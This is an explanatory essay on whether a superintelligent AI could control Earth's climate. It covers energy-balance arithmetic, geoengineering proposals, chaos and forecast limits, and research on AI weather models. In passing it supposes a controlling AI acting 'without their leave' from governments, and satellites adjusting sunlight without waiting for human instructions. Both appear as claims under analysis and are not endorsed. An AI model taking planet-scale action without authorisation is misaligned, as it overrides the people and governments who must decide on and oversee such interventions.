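# Could a superintelligent system control the climate, and what would that require?

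## What it would mean to control the climate

Controlling the climate means deliberately and continually adjusting the Earth's climate towards a chosen state. Nobody has done this, but since the 1940s some scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs have argued that people or machines could. In the most ambitious version of the idea, the controller is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task but would still be bound by physical law.

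Controlling the weather is different from controlling the climate. Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a given time, such as rain over Lisbon this afternoon. Climate is the statistics of weather over decades, such as how often and how hard it rains in Lisbon in October. Weakening a single hurricane might leave the climate unchanged, and a government that cooled the whole planet by a degree still couldn't choose whether it rained in a particular place on a particular day.

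### Who has made the claim

At the end of 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, they agreed that deliberate weather modification might be possible. Von Neumann went much further in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for Fortune magazine. He reasoned that the important factor is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth keeps, and that this fraction "seems to be subject to delicate influences". His example was the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, whose dust stayed in the stratosphere for about three years. He estimated that if the dust had stayed for fifteen years, it might have cooled the world by six degrees (Fahrenheit, judging by the rest of the passage).

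Von Neumann thought that some means already existed, such as spreading dark material on ice to melt it, for an investment on the scale of a railway system. He saw predicting the effects in detail as the hard part. He expected science to solve that soon, and intervention to follow within "a few decades" and eventually produce "rather fantastic effects", including weaker hurricanes. He was largely right about prediction, since computers now forecast the weather routinely, but wrong about control. The American Institute of Physics records that the visionary projects of the period mostly ended in the mid-1970s.

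J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology theorist, proposed a specific machine in a 2008 talk, which the Foresight Institute published in revised form as *The weather machine*. It would consist of hydrogen balloons between a millimetre and a centimetre across, with diamond shells about a nanometre thick, floating about twenty miles up. Each would hold a mirror that tilts on radio command. About five quintillion of the centimetre size would cover the globe, and Hall put their total mass at ten million tonnes. He called the result "essentially a programmable greenhouse gas" that would let its owners set the climate "to whatever we wanted it to be". He also described the proposal as "a work of futurism, not engineering". His calculations were rough, and the factories that could make such balloons do not exist.

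James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia theory (the view that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable), wrote about why intelligent machines would want to regulate the climate. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from his book *Novacene*, he predicted self-designing machines thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. At first, he wrote, these machines "will need us and the whole organic world to continue to regulate the climate". He told Science Focus, in the interview *James Lovelock*, that self-interest would oblige them to help keep the planet cool. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he expected them to take up other forms of geoengineering, but none of these articles explains how they would do it.

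The computer scientist Andrew Ng has made the most modest and practical proposal. In *How AI Can Help Counteract Climate Change*, a letter written the week before the COP27 climate summit of November 2022, he proposed spraying fine reflective particles high in the atmosphere, using AI to design and fly the aircraft, model the effects on temperature, crops and wind, and work out which particles to release, where and when. In a later letter from Davos, *How to Cool a Warming Planet*, he estimated that reflecting 1% of sunlight would bring "around 1 degree Celsius of cooling". He acknowledged that the cooling would be uneven and suggested starting with experiments that aim for far less than 0.1 degrees.

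The best-known recent proposal to control the climate came from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla. Business Today's *Elon Musk's next frontier* (2025) dates his first post on the subject to 3 November 2025. Landymore's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Control Climate* quotes him as writing that a large solar-powered constellation of AI satellites "would be able to prevent global warming by making tiny adjustments" to the sunlight reaching Earth. Musk answered "Yes" when someone asked how the satellites could do this without destabilising the climate or starting a fight over who controlled them.

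Benzinga's *Elon Musk Warns Clean Energy Alone Won't Stop Earth's Climate Crisis* (2026) reports that Musk returned to the theme in August 2026, in reply to a post about a "superintelligent Dyson swarm" (a cloud of machines around the Sun that run on its light). He spoke of "sentient satellites" at a Lagrange point between the Earth and the Sun, where a spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth, and of electromagnetic launchers on the Moon to send them there. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he knows how to save Earth* (2026) describes satellites that would adjust themselves continuously without waiting for human instructions. Business Today's *'It will be game over'* notes that the technology, infrastructure and international agreements for this do not exist.

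Intelligence serves a different purpose in each of these proposals. Von Neumann wanted calculation for prediction. Hall's balloons need only simple computers, but he lacked a way to manufacture the balloons. Ng treats AI as a tool for human planners, while Musk would make it the operator. So evidence for one of these claims often has little bearing on the others.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, disagrees with people who would accept worse climate change in the short term to develop a superintelligence that will then solve it. In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Friedman (2026) likens this attitude to religious fervour, in which no price "in dollars or carbon" is too high. Whether the trade makes sense depends on what such a system could do.

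### The energy balance

The Earth warms when it takes in more energy than it gives off, and cools when it takes in less. Jason Crawford gives the figures in *“Stopping climate change” is the wrong goal*, a chapter of his book arguing for climate control. The Sun delivers about 173,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) to the Earth. The planet reflects roughly 30% of that and absorbs about 122,000 TW. It radiates nearly all of the absorbed energy back to space as infrared heat, and the remaining 300 TW or so warms the planet.

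Climate scientists usually divide by the Earth's surface, 510 trillion square metres. Incoming sunlight then averages about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²), absorbed sunlight about 240, and the surplus about 0.6. If *a* stands for the reflected fraction, the absorbed sunlight *F* is

*F* = (1 − *a*) × 340 W/m²

If Earth reflects 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, it absorbs an average of 238 W/m². Reflecting 31% instead would reduce the amount absorbed by 3.4 W/m².

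Scientists measure an outside push on the energy balance as radiative forcing, also in watts per square metre. The commonly used figure for a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air is about 4 W/m², so reflecting an extra 1% of incoming sunlight would offset about 85% of that forcing.

To a first approximation, the effect on temperature follows from the physics of radiation. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a small fractional change in the energy it absorbs changes its temperature by a quarter of that fraction. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C). Losing 3.4 of the 239 W/m² it absorbs is a 1.4% reduction, which lowers that temperature by 0.36%, or 0.9 degrees. Ng's figure of around 1 °C is close to this result, which leaves out effects that amplify the change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more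 heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. These effects are why the usual central estimate of the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is nearer 3 °C than 1 °C, and they would amplify cooling too. Ng's number is therefore probably low for the long run, if his 1% means a net addition to what the planet already reflects.

A shade in space would have to block somewhat more sunlight, because the planet would have reflected 30% of it anyway. Dimming the Sun by 1% cuts absorbed energy by about 2.4 W/m², so cancelling a doubling of CO2 would take a dimming of about 1.7%. That percentage fits Musk's "tiny adjustments", but the hardware would not be tiny, since even 1% of the Earth's disc, seen from the Sun, is about 1.3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Peru.

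Hall's arithmetic needs a similar correction. He compared about one kilowatt per square metre of sunlight with about one watt of forcing from carbon dioxide and concluded that his machine would be a thousand times stronger. But sunlight delivers a kilowatt per square metre only when the Sun is high, while the forcing is an average over the whole globe, day and night. Averaged the same way, incoming sunlight is about 340 watts per square metre and the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide is about 4, a ratio of about 85. That would still be enough to overwhelm the greenhouse effect of human emissions and to freeze the planet.

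All these schemes work by redirecting energy that is already flowing. Humanity uses about 20 TW, by Crawford's count, while 1% of incoming sunlight is about 1,700 TW, so nobody could heat or cool the planet by supplying the power directly. Crawford is encouraged that the surplus of incoming energy over outgoing energy is less than 0.2% of the energy coming in. He finds the same pattern in carbon dioxide. In the 2000s, nature and industry together put about 760 billion tonnes a year into the air, and only 14 billion tonnes stayed there. He is right that a small change can tip the balance, but a small change is also hard to detect, because natural fluctuations in the large flows can hide it.

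Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the Earth system to change the climate. It can alter the Earth's energy balance in two main ways. Solar radiation modification (SRM) cools the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back to space. Its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), puts fine reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. This is the spraying that Ng proposes. Carbon dioxide removal (CDR) takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it durably, so that more heat escapes.

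### The parts of a control system

Affecting the climate is only part of controlling it. Industry already alters it on a planetary scale, but unintentionally and with no means of correcting the result. A thermostat-like controller for the Earth would need six things.

Suppose the target were to hold warming at 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. The controller would need measurements of the present temperature and a model that converts the gap between that temperature and the target into an action, such as releasing a certain number of extra tonnes of particles this year. It would need actuators, the physical means by which a controller acts on a system, which here are the aircraft, their airfields and the factories that make the particles. It would also need feedback, which means measuring the effect of each action and using the result to correct the next one. Finally, it would need authority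 to act, because the aircraft could not release particles if no government let them fly.

A controller's model of the climate and the feedback it receives can partly substitute for each other, and a good deal of disagreement is about how far. A controller with a perfect model could compute the right action once and never check the result, while one with quick, clear feedback could get by on a crude model, as a household thermostat does. The British climatologist Hubert Lamb emphasized the model almost exclusively. According to the American Institute of Physics, he suggested around 1970 that nobody should intervene until a system for forecasting the natural climate had worked for perhaps a hundred years. Crawford puts more emphasis on feedback and wants "a dynamic system of monitoring and control" that adapts as knowledge improves. How much a controller can rely on feedback depends on how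 quickly its errors show up and whether anyone can undo them.

### Four grades of control

The phrase "controlling the climate" covers at least four different tasks.

Holding the global mean temperature steady means controlling one number, which changes over years and decades. The energy balance shows directly whether to warm or cool the planet. Musk's satellites and Ng's first experiments are meant for this kind of control.

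Shaping regional climate means controlling many variables at once, such as summer heat in Spain, monsoon rain in India and winter snow in Canada. Hall claimed that land in northern Canada and Russia could become as valuable as California. In control theory, holding several independent quantities at chosen values generally takes at least as many independent levers. Uniformly dimming the Sun is a single lever, so it can restore the world's average temperature and still leave some regions too warm or too dry.

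Steering particular weather events is a different problem, because the controller must work with the current state of the atmosphere and act within days. Examples include von Neumann's idea of weakening hurricanes and Hall's suggestion that varying sunlight over tens or hundreds of miles would probably affect daily weather.

Directing ecosystems means changing which organisms live where and what they do, for example how much carbon a forest stores or whether a species spreads or dies out. The actuators may themselves be living things, which can reproduce, migrate and evolve after their release. Lovelock's machines would depend on this grade of control, since they would rely on the living world to keep the planet cool.

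Achieving one of these grades of control does not necessarily lead to the next. A government might hold the global temperature steady for a century without ever deflecting a storm, and someone might transform an ecosystem by releasing one insect without changing the temperature. Advocates still tend to shift between grades. Von Neumann, for example, moved within a page from the Krakatoa eruption, which is evidence about the global average temperature, to tropical storms, to which the eruption is irrelevant.

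### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case that a superintelligence could control the climate runs as follows, with the main doubt about each premise beside it.

1. The Earth system is lawful. A lawful system can still defeat forecasting, because of chaos: tiny differences in the starting state grow until forecasts fail.
2. Enough intelligence can model it. Intelligence cannot replace missing data, and machine-learning methods train on records that do not represent a warmer future, as RealClimate (2026) warns.
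3. Small interventions have large effects. A large effect may fall in the wrong place, or look no different from natural variation.
4. The system could build and run the means. Mines, factories and aircraft take time that faster thinking may not shorten by much.
5. Governments would let it act, or it could act without their leave. Countries want different climates, and those that expect to lose would resist.

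The conclusion requires all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. They aren't independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly confidence falls when a conclusion depends on several premises. More intelligence could plausibly strengthen the second, fourth and fifth premises, but the first and third are about the Earth and don't depend on what anyone builds.

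The premises also apply differently to each grade of control, as the third premise shows most clearly. For global temperature, it rests on the energy balance, where a 1% change has a large and fairly predictable effect. For a single storm, it rests on chaos, which works against the second premise. If a slight nudge can redirect a storm, a slight error in measuring the atmosphere can also spoil the forecast needed to decide where to nudge it.

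## Measuring, modelling and predicting the Earth system

A climate controller would need, among other things, measurements and a predictive model. Both already exist for the atmosphere, and weather services use them several times a day. Some forecast errors come from imperfect reasoning, and a superintelligence might remove those. Others come from missing measurements or from the atmosphere's inherent unpredictability.

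### From observations to a forecast

Forecasters begin with readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. Coverage is much thinner over the Southern Ocean than over Europe, and many satellite instruments measure only radiation, from which forecasters infer temperature and humidity.

Data assimilation combines these patchy readings with a model forecast to get the best estimate of the complete present state, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose last night's forecast for this morning at one location was 15 °C, give or take 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, give or take 1. The standard method weights each value by the inverse square of its error, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast. The combined estimate is 13.4 °C, with an error of about 0.9 degrees, smaller than the error of either source alone. Weather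 services do this for a vast number of quantities at once. Because the model's equations link wind, pressure and temperature, a reading in one place also improves the estimate in places without instruments.

Observations capture large weather systems well but small ones poorly. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that observations a few tens of kilometres apart determine the large patterns with little error, but that errors at scales of about a kilometre are almost as large as they could be.

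A traditional weather model then moves this state forward in time by solving the equations of fluid motion (the Navier–Stokes equations), together with equations for heat and moisture, on a three-dimensional grid of boxes. In the best global models the boxes are around 10 kilometres wide, and the model treats the air inside each one as uniform. Single clouds and the flow of air over small mountains are too small for the grid to resolve, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas called parameterisations. Forecasters usually run an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the spread of the results shows how far to trust the forecast. Palmer notes that the atmosphere is predictable for about two weeks on average, but sometimes for longer and sometimes for less.

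An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past atmospheric states to produce forecasts without solving the physical equations. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (a reanalysis) that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced by applying one modern data assimilation system to decades of old observations. From about 40 years of this record, the network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its state at a given moment. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each output back in as the next input.

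These models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*). Once trained, they also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*). So a learning system has already improved on forecasting rules that experts refined for decades, which supports the claim that more intelligence would improve prediction.

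But the AI models still depend on the physical ones, and would deteriorate if those did. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that physical models produce the reanalyses on which the networks train and, in most cases, the starting states from which they forecast. Some newer systems, such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, learn to forecast directly from observations, but the observational products they use also incorporate physical modelling.

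Many AI models also blur their forecasts because they are trained to minimise average error. If a storm might arrive at either of two places, a sharp forecast of the wrong one is penalised both for missing the real storm and for predicting one that didn't happen, so the network scores better on average by predicting a weak storm spread across both. Some newer models generate many sharp forecasts instead of a single averaged one.

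### Why forecasts fail after some days

In the simplest account of chaos, errors double in a fixed time. If the initial error is δ₀ and the doubling time is *d*, the error after a time *t* is δ₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some limit Δ, which happens at

*T* = *d* × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

Halving the initial error δ₀ adds exactly one doubling time to the forecast horizon *T*, however good the measurements already are. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate therefore adds about ten doubling times. In a 1972 talk that Palmer describes, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of cyclones double about every three days. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast horizon by about a month.

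Pinball shows how quickly the precision needed for prediction grows. Heninger (2023) calculated in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. An initial uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces, so predicting a thirteenth would require locating the ball to within a fifth of an atom's width.

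Under this simple account, a forecaster could predict as far ahead as desired by continuing to improve the measurements. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this does not hold for the atmosphere, because errors in individual clouds double faster than errors in cyclones, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still. Better instruments therefore confine the remaining error to smaller scales, where it grows more quickly. He proposed that two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

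The limit follows from a short scaling argument, which Palmer set out in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. In three-dimensional turbulence, the typical speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, which is proportional to size to the power 2/3. Now assume that an error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large. Halving the size multiplies that time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If τ is the time an error takes to make the final jump to the largest scale, then an error that starts at a vanishingly small scale reaches the largest scale after

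*T* = τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ

The table applies this to a weather system 1,000 kilometres across.

| Size of the largest eddies that the starting state gets wrong | Time until the error reaches 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 1.00 τ |
| 250 km | 1.63 τ |
| 125 km | 2.03 τ |
| 63 km | 2.28 τ |
| 31 km | 2.43 τ |
| 1 km | 2.68 τ |
| vanishingly small | 2.70 τ |

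Almost all the benefit comes from the first few halvings. If τ were, for illustration, five days, the ceiling would be about 13.5 days, and eliminating every error smaller than a kilometre would add about three hours.

The argument shows that a limit exists but does not determine its length, because the turnover time sets τ only up to an unknown factor. The argument also depends on how energy is distributed across scales. When energy falls off more steeply towards small scales, as in two-dimensional turbulence, small eddies take as long to turn over as large ones. *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) shows that each halving then extends the forecast by as much as the one before, so the series has no finite sum. At large scales the atmosphere behaves roughly like a two-dimensional fluid, and Chen and colleagues put the change in its energy spectrum at about 400 kilometres. The limit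 would still be finite, because the small scales contribute a finite sum and an error needs only a few equal steps to grow through the large ones.

Nobody has proved that the limit on weather prediction is a property of the Navier–Stokes equations. Palmer notes that the question is related to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Critics have also objected that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, and he later accepted this, so estimates of the limit have to come from other work. Vonich and Hakim (2026) collect several in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. The two-week figure goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. A 2019 study estimated that useful forecasts in the middle latitudes could reach about 15 days if initial errors were a tenth of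 today's. Simulations fine enough to represent thunderstorms gave limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The average of a large ensemble retained some skill for about 23 days.

On one estimate, even measuring the air almost perfectly would gain a superintelligence very little forecast time. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, derive how small the initial error would have to be before it would again double at fixed intervals. They take a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, which turn over in about 100 seconds. On their formula, extending the forecast by one turnover time this way would require shrinking the initial error by a factor of roughly 10^13,700.

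Long before that, the error would be smaller than the random motion of molecules. Valadão and colleagues tested the effect of this motion in a simplified model of turbulence that keeps the full range of scales but has no spatial layout. They started two copies from exactly the same state and gave each its own random molecular noise. The copies still diverged, and once the difference had outgrown the smallest eddies, it grew at the same rate as in runs without noise. If air behaves like their model, we could not forecast arbitrarily far ahead even with a perfect measurement of the present.

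### The dispute over AI models and the two-week limit

AI weather models learn from data instead of solving the equations behind Lorenz's argument, so the same limit might not apply to them. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this in 2023, in work that Palmer describes. They compared pairs of forecasts that started from slightly different states, then repeated the comparison with the initial difference 1,000 times smaller. In a physics-based model, the tiny differences grew very rapidly at first, and faster still on a finer grid. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, did not show this rapid initial growth.

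This failure does little harm to ordinary forecasts at present, because errors in today's measurements are still so large that they spoil a forecast before the butterfly effect does (Sidik, 2023, *AI meets its match*). It would do more harm to anyone who used an AI model to work out how much forecasts would improve with better measurements, or how a very small push would change a storm.

Newer models that generate whole ensembles may share the flaw, though the evidence is thin. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over five days from a single start date, 26 June 2021. Errors in all four spread to larger scales in a realistic way. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with errors that were already as large as they could get, so the test could not show how small errors grow in those models. The fourth, a hybrid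 of physics and machine learning called NeuralGCM, started with errors less than a tenth the size of the physics-based ensemble's, and these did not grow as expected.

Vonich and Hakim reached the opposite conclusion using GraphCast, an AI weather model developed by Google DeepMind. They made 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, traced the error back through the network to the starting state, adjusted that state slightly and ran the forecast again, repeating the process hundreds of times. They started with two days of weather and lengthened the period three days at a time, because fitting a long period in one go is much harder. The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. They also optimised 61 of the forecasts over 32 days. These still matched large-scale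 pressure patterns better than chance after 33 days, and stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days.

They infer from this that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, and that the atmosphere's large patterns are predictable for at least a month. If so, a superintelligence would have far more room to improve forecasts than Lorenz's argument allows.

However, they chose the starting states using knowledge of the weather that followed, which no forecaster has. Their results indicate that little of the gain remains without that knowledge. When they added the average of all their adjustments to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from changes specific to each day. When they fed the adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the adjustment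 was probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only some of the quantities they had adjusted.

Still, overfitting does not fully explain the result. The researchers could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match, and their adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in a starting state. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements independently suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from a suitable starting state. It does not show whether anyone could identify that state in advance, or whether an atmosphere with thunderstorms would stay on the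 same path.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the skill of AI models and their missing butterfly effect to coarse training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, and most networks are trained on it only in steps of 6 to 24 hours, so they learn the average influence of small, fast motions on large ones without learning the motions themselves. Because the networks do not represent these motions, they avoid the small-scale errors that ruin forecasts.

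They tested this first on Lorenz 96, a small mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of the fast detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. When the data contained all the detail, errors grew explosively, as they do in the real equations, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

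They then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, the growth of small errors became more like that in a physical model, and the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call this the true butterfly effect, because even the one-hour version learned from coarse data. That version also has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its errors accumulate faster, and more realistic physics can't explain the whole drop in range.

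In their oddest experiment, they trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so solving the physical equations in reverse makes tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 reconstructed earlier weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts. Such a network has learned a smoothed version of the atmosphere, which loses less information than the real one.

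If this explanation is right, Vonich and Hakim's month of forecast skill applies more to the smoothed atmosphere than to the real one. Their inference from the missing butterfly effect is the weakest part of their case, because coarse data would remove that effect from an AI model even if the effect limits real forecasts. For a controller, the safest estimate is that nearly perfect observations and models would extend useful daily forecasts from about ten days to two to three weeks.

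### Why climate statistics stay predictable

Climate models can estimate the chance of rain on an average October day in Lisbon in the 2050s, but they cannot predict whether it will rain there on 14 October 2050. The weather on a given day depends on the state of the atmosphere shortly before, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, that state cannot be predicted more than a few weeks ahead. Climate statistics depend mostly on factors that chaos has little effect on, such as the strength of sunlight, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, the position of mountains and coasts, and the heat stored in the ocean. Two runs of a climate model from slightly different starting states will produce different storms on different days, but nearly the same climate when averaged over enough decades.

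This is why people confidently forecast that January in Chicago will be colder than July. It is also why the limit on weather forecasts does not, by itself, show that the global temperature can't be held steady.

Chaos could still make the statistics of some systems unpredictable. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that the statistics may drift unpredictably, or that the system may have several modes of behaviour and settle into one depending on how it started. Some oceanographers suspect that the Atlantic's overturning circulation has two such modes. Over a few decades, the climate's own slow fluctuations, called internal variability, also blur the averages, so a controller would have to wait longer to see the effects of its actions.

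### Clouds, rainfall and climates that nobody has observed

Weather forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Climate scientists can't check their predictions for an Earth with twice its pre-industrial carbon dioxide in this way, because nobody has yet observed one, let alone one that also has a layer of reflective particles.

Clouds account for much of the uncertainty about future warming. Low, thick clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin ones warm it by trapping heat. Clouds reflect roughly 45 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe. If warming changed that by only 4%, the difference would be about 1.8 watts per square metre, nearly half the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Many of the clouds that matter most are a few hundred metres deep, but the grid boxes in a climate model are often 100 kilometres wide, so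 modellers have to represent these clouds with formulas. Different reasonable formulas predict different cloud responses to warming. This is a large part of why the usual likely range for the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide runs from about 2.5 °C to 4 °C.

Regional rainfall is even harder to predict. Models agree that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, but they agree much less on how winds will shift and carry the moisture. If two models differ by 200 kilometres in where a rain belt moves, a region at its edge may become wetter in one and drier in the other, even though both give the same global average. This uncertainty affects the quantities that anyone trying to shape regional climates would want to control.

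Palmer traces some of these errors to the formulas many modellers use. In most climate models, the average state of the air in a grid box fully determines the effect of the clouds inside it. In reality, many arrangements of clouds fit the same average state, so he argues for adding a random element to the formulas, as most weather models already do.

AI models that learn from past weather data instead may fail when conditions lie outside their training record, and record-breaking events test this. Beucler and colleagues report that AI weather models can do worse than physical ones on extremes with no match in the training data. AI models can also struggle with storm strength even when there is a precedent. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, the models they examined predicted the track fairly well for the first few days but struggled to represent the storm's intensity. This fits a known fault of ERA5,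 which also misrepresents the intensity of such storms. A small additional model, working from the forecast of the storm's surroundings, recovered much of the skill for maximum wind speed, so that forecast contained information about intensity that the main model had not used.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that a neural network can apply what it learned from an event in one region to a similar event elsewhere, including work on the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. An event that sets a record in one city may have precedents elsewhere. This transfer helps less when the whole planet enters a new state, because no region has an example to learn from.

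That problem is most serious for climate emulators, which are fast statistical or neural approximations of slow physical climate models. A controller would want one because it might need to compare thousands of schedules for cooling the planet, and a full climate model can take weeks or months to simulate a century. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that emulators can closely reproduce the main statistics of the simulations they were trained on. But an emulator also copies the original model's errors, so if the model's cloud formula is wrong, thousands of quick runs will repeat the mistake.

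Beucler and colleagues set two minimum requirements for using AI in climate modelling. Greenhouse gases, aerosols and other drivers must enter the model explicitly, so that a user can change one without changing the others, and developers must test the model on conditions unlike those in its training data. The first requirement matters for climate control because carbon dioxide and temperature have risen together in the observed record, so a network trained on that record alone could easily learn that one always accompanies the other. Reflecting sunlight would keep temperature down while carbon dioxide stayed high, and a network that had learned only the association would give a confident and possibly wrong answer. Beucler and colleagues conclude that learning such responses from observations alone "appears infeasible".

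Training on simulations would supply the missing combinations, but the emulator would also learn the physical model's assumptions. The coarse data that make AI weather models accurate may also make it harder to predict the climate's response. Developers usually average the output of detailed climate simulations to boxes of about 100 kilometres, and sometimes to daily means, before training an emulator. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that this can discard physics that the climate's response depends on, and note that simple data-driven models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to an outside push.

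### What more intelligence could add

A superintelligence could improve parts of the measurement, modelling and prediction of the Earth system even without new instruments. Evidence that ERA5 makes the Hadley circulation too weak suggests that it might extract more from existing observations through better data assimilation. AI researchers are already working on this. Beucler and colleagues describe methods that start with a generative model's guess about plausible states of the atmosphere and then condition it on sparse readings. One of these methods has produced kilometre-scale maps of surface weather from station data. A superintelligence could also write faster code, combine models more cleverly, and work out where an extra instrument would be most useful.

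A superintelligent system could also reduce the uncertainty about clouds. The equations for moving air are known, so a sufficiently large computer could simulate individual clouds instead of approximating them with formulas. This would depend more on computing power than on data. Some processes, such as how ice crystals form on different kinds of dust, would still require laboratory measurements. It is unclear how much uncertainty would remain.

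Reasoning cannot replace information that nobody collected. Two theories of cloud behaviour might fit every past observation equally well but predict different climates if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. A superintelligence could notice the disagreement and design a measurement to settle it, but someone would still have to make the measurement. If the theories differ only in a warmer world, that might not be possible until the world warms. A superintelligence also could not work out yesterday's kilometre-scale winds over an ocean where no instrument recorded them or their effects.

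Heninger and Johnson use this to argue more generally against expecting too much of a superintelligence. They argue that chaos prevents approximate knowledge of the present from giving approximate knowledge of the distant future. This contrasts with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to a vast enough intellect that knew the position of everything and all the forces of nature. Chaotic systems amplify the errors from imprecise instruments and rounded calculations, as well as the uncertainty from thermal noise and quantum effects, which nobody can remove. Heninger and Johnson conclude that such systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, because plans that depend on long predictions become impossible for everyone.

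This account holds up well for daily weather. It assumes that forecast errors double at a fixed rate, so better measurements bring small gains without end. Lorenz's argument that these gains add up to a finite total would make it stronger. The account's claim that simulations become useless after about ten days is too pessimistic, at least for the averages of large ensembles.

The implications for other tasks are much less clear. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group that also published Heninger and Johnson's essay, compares three games. Most people already play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, the best computers have far surpassed the best humans. In pinball, nobody can plan through a long series of bounces. A superintelligence would have an enormous advantage only in games that resemble chess. AI Impacts also points out that good rules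 of thumb for a chaotic system are difficult to work out, so intelligence gives some advantage even there, though the benefit of adding more shrinks.

Critics reply that this does not show how much regularity is left to find. Humans face the same chaos, yet they have built weather satellites and eradicated smallpox, because much of the world is predictable enough for planning. An argument that chaos makes large achievements impossible for a superintelligence would also have ruled out these human achievements. Showing that a superintelligence could do little more would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the useful patterns. One LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* said that the essay mixes two questions: what even a superintelligence could not do, and how much more it could do than people.

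The history of weather forecasting gives some support to the critics. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather purely from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it with 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely resembled today and copy what happened next. Neural networks found a method that needs far less data, and using coarse data helped them avoid the fastest-growing errors. The estimate applied to only one way of using the data and could not account for better methods that were still unknown.

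Lorenz's limit is less likely to be overcome in the same way, because it comes from how errors grow in the atmosphere, not from how forecasters use data. There is no comparable theory of how much predictions of clouds, regional rainfall and the response to a new intervention can improve. Evidence so far indicates that progress on these depends on computing power and new observations as well as ideas.

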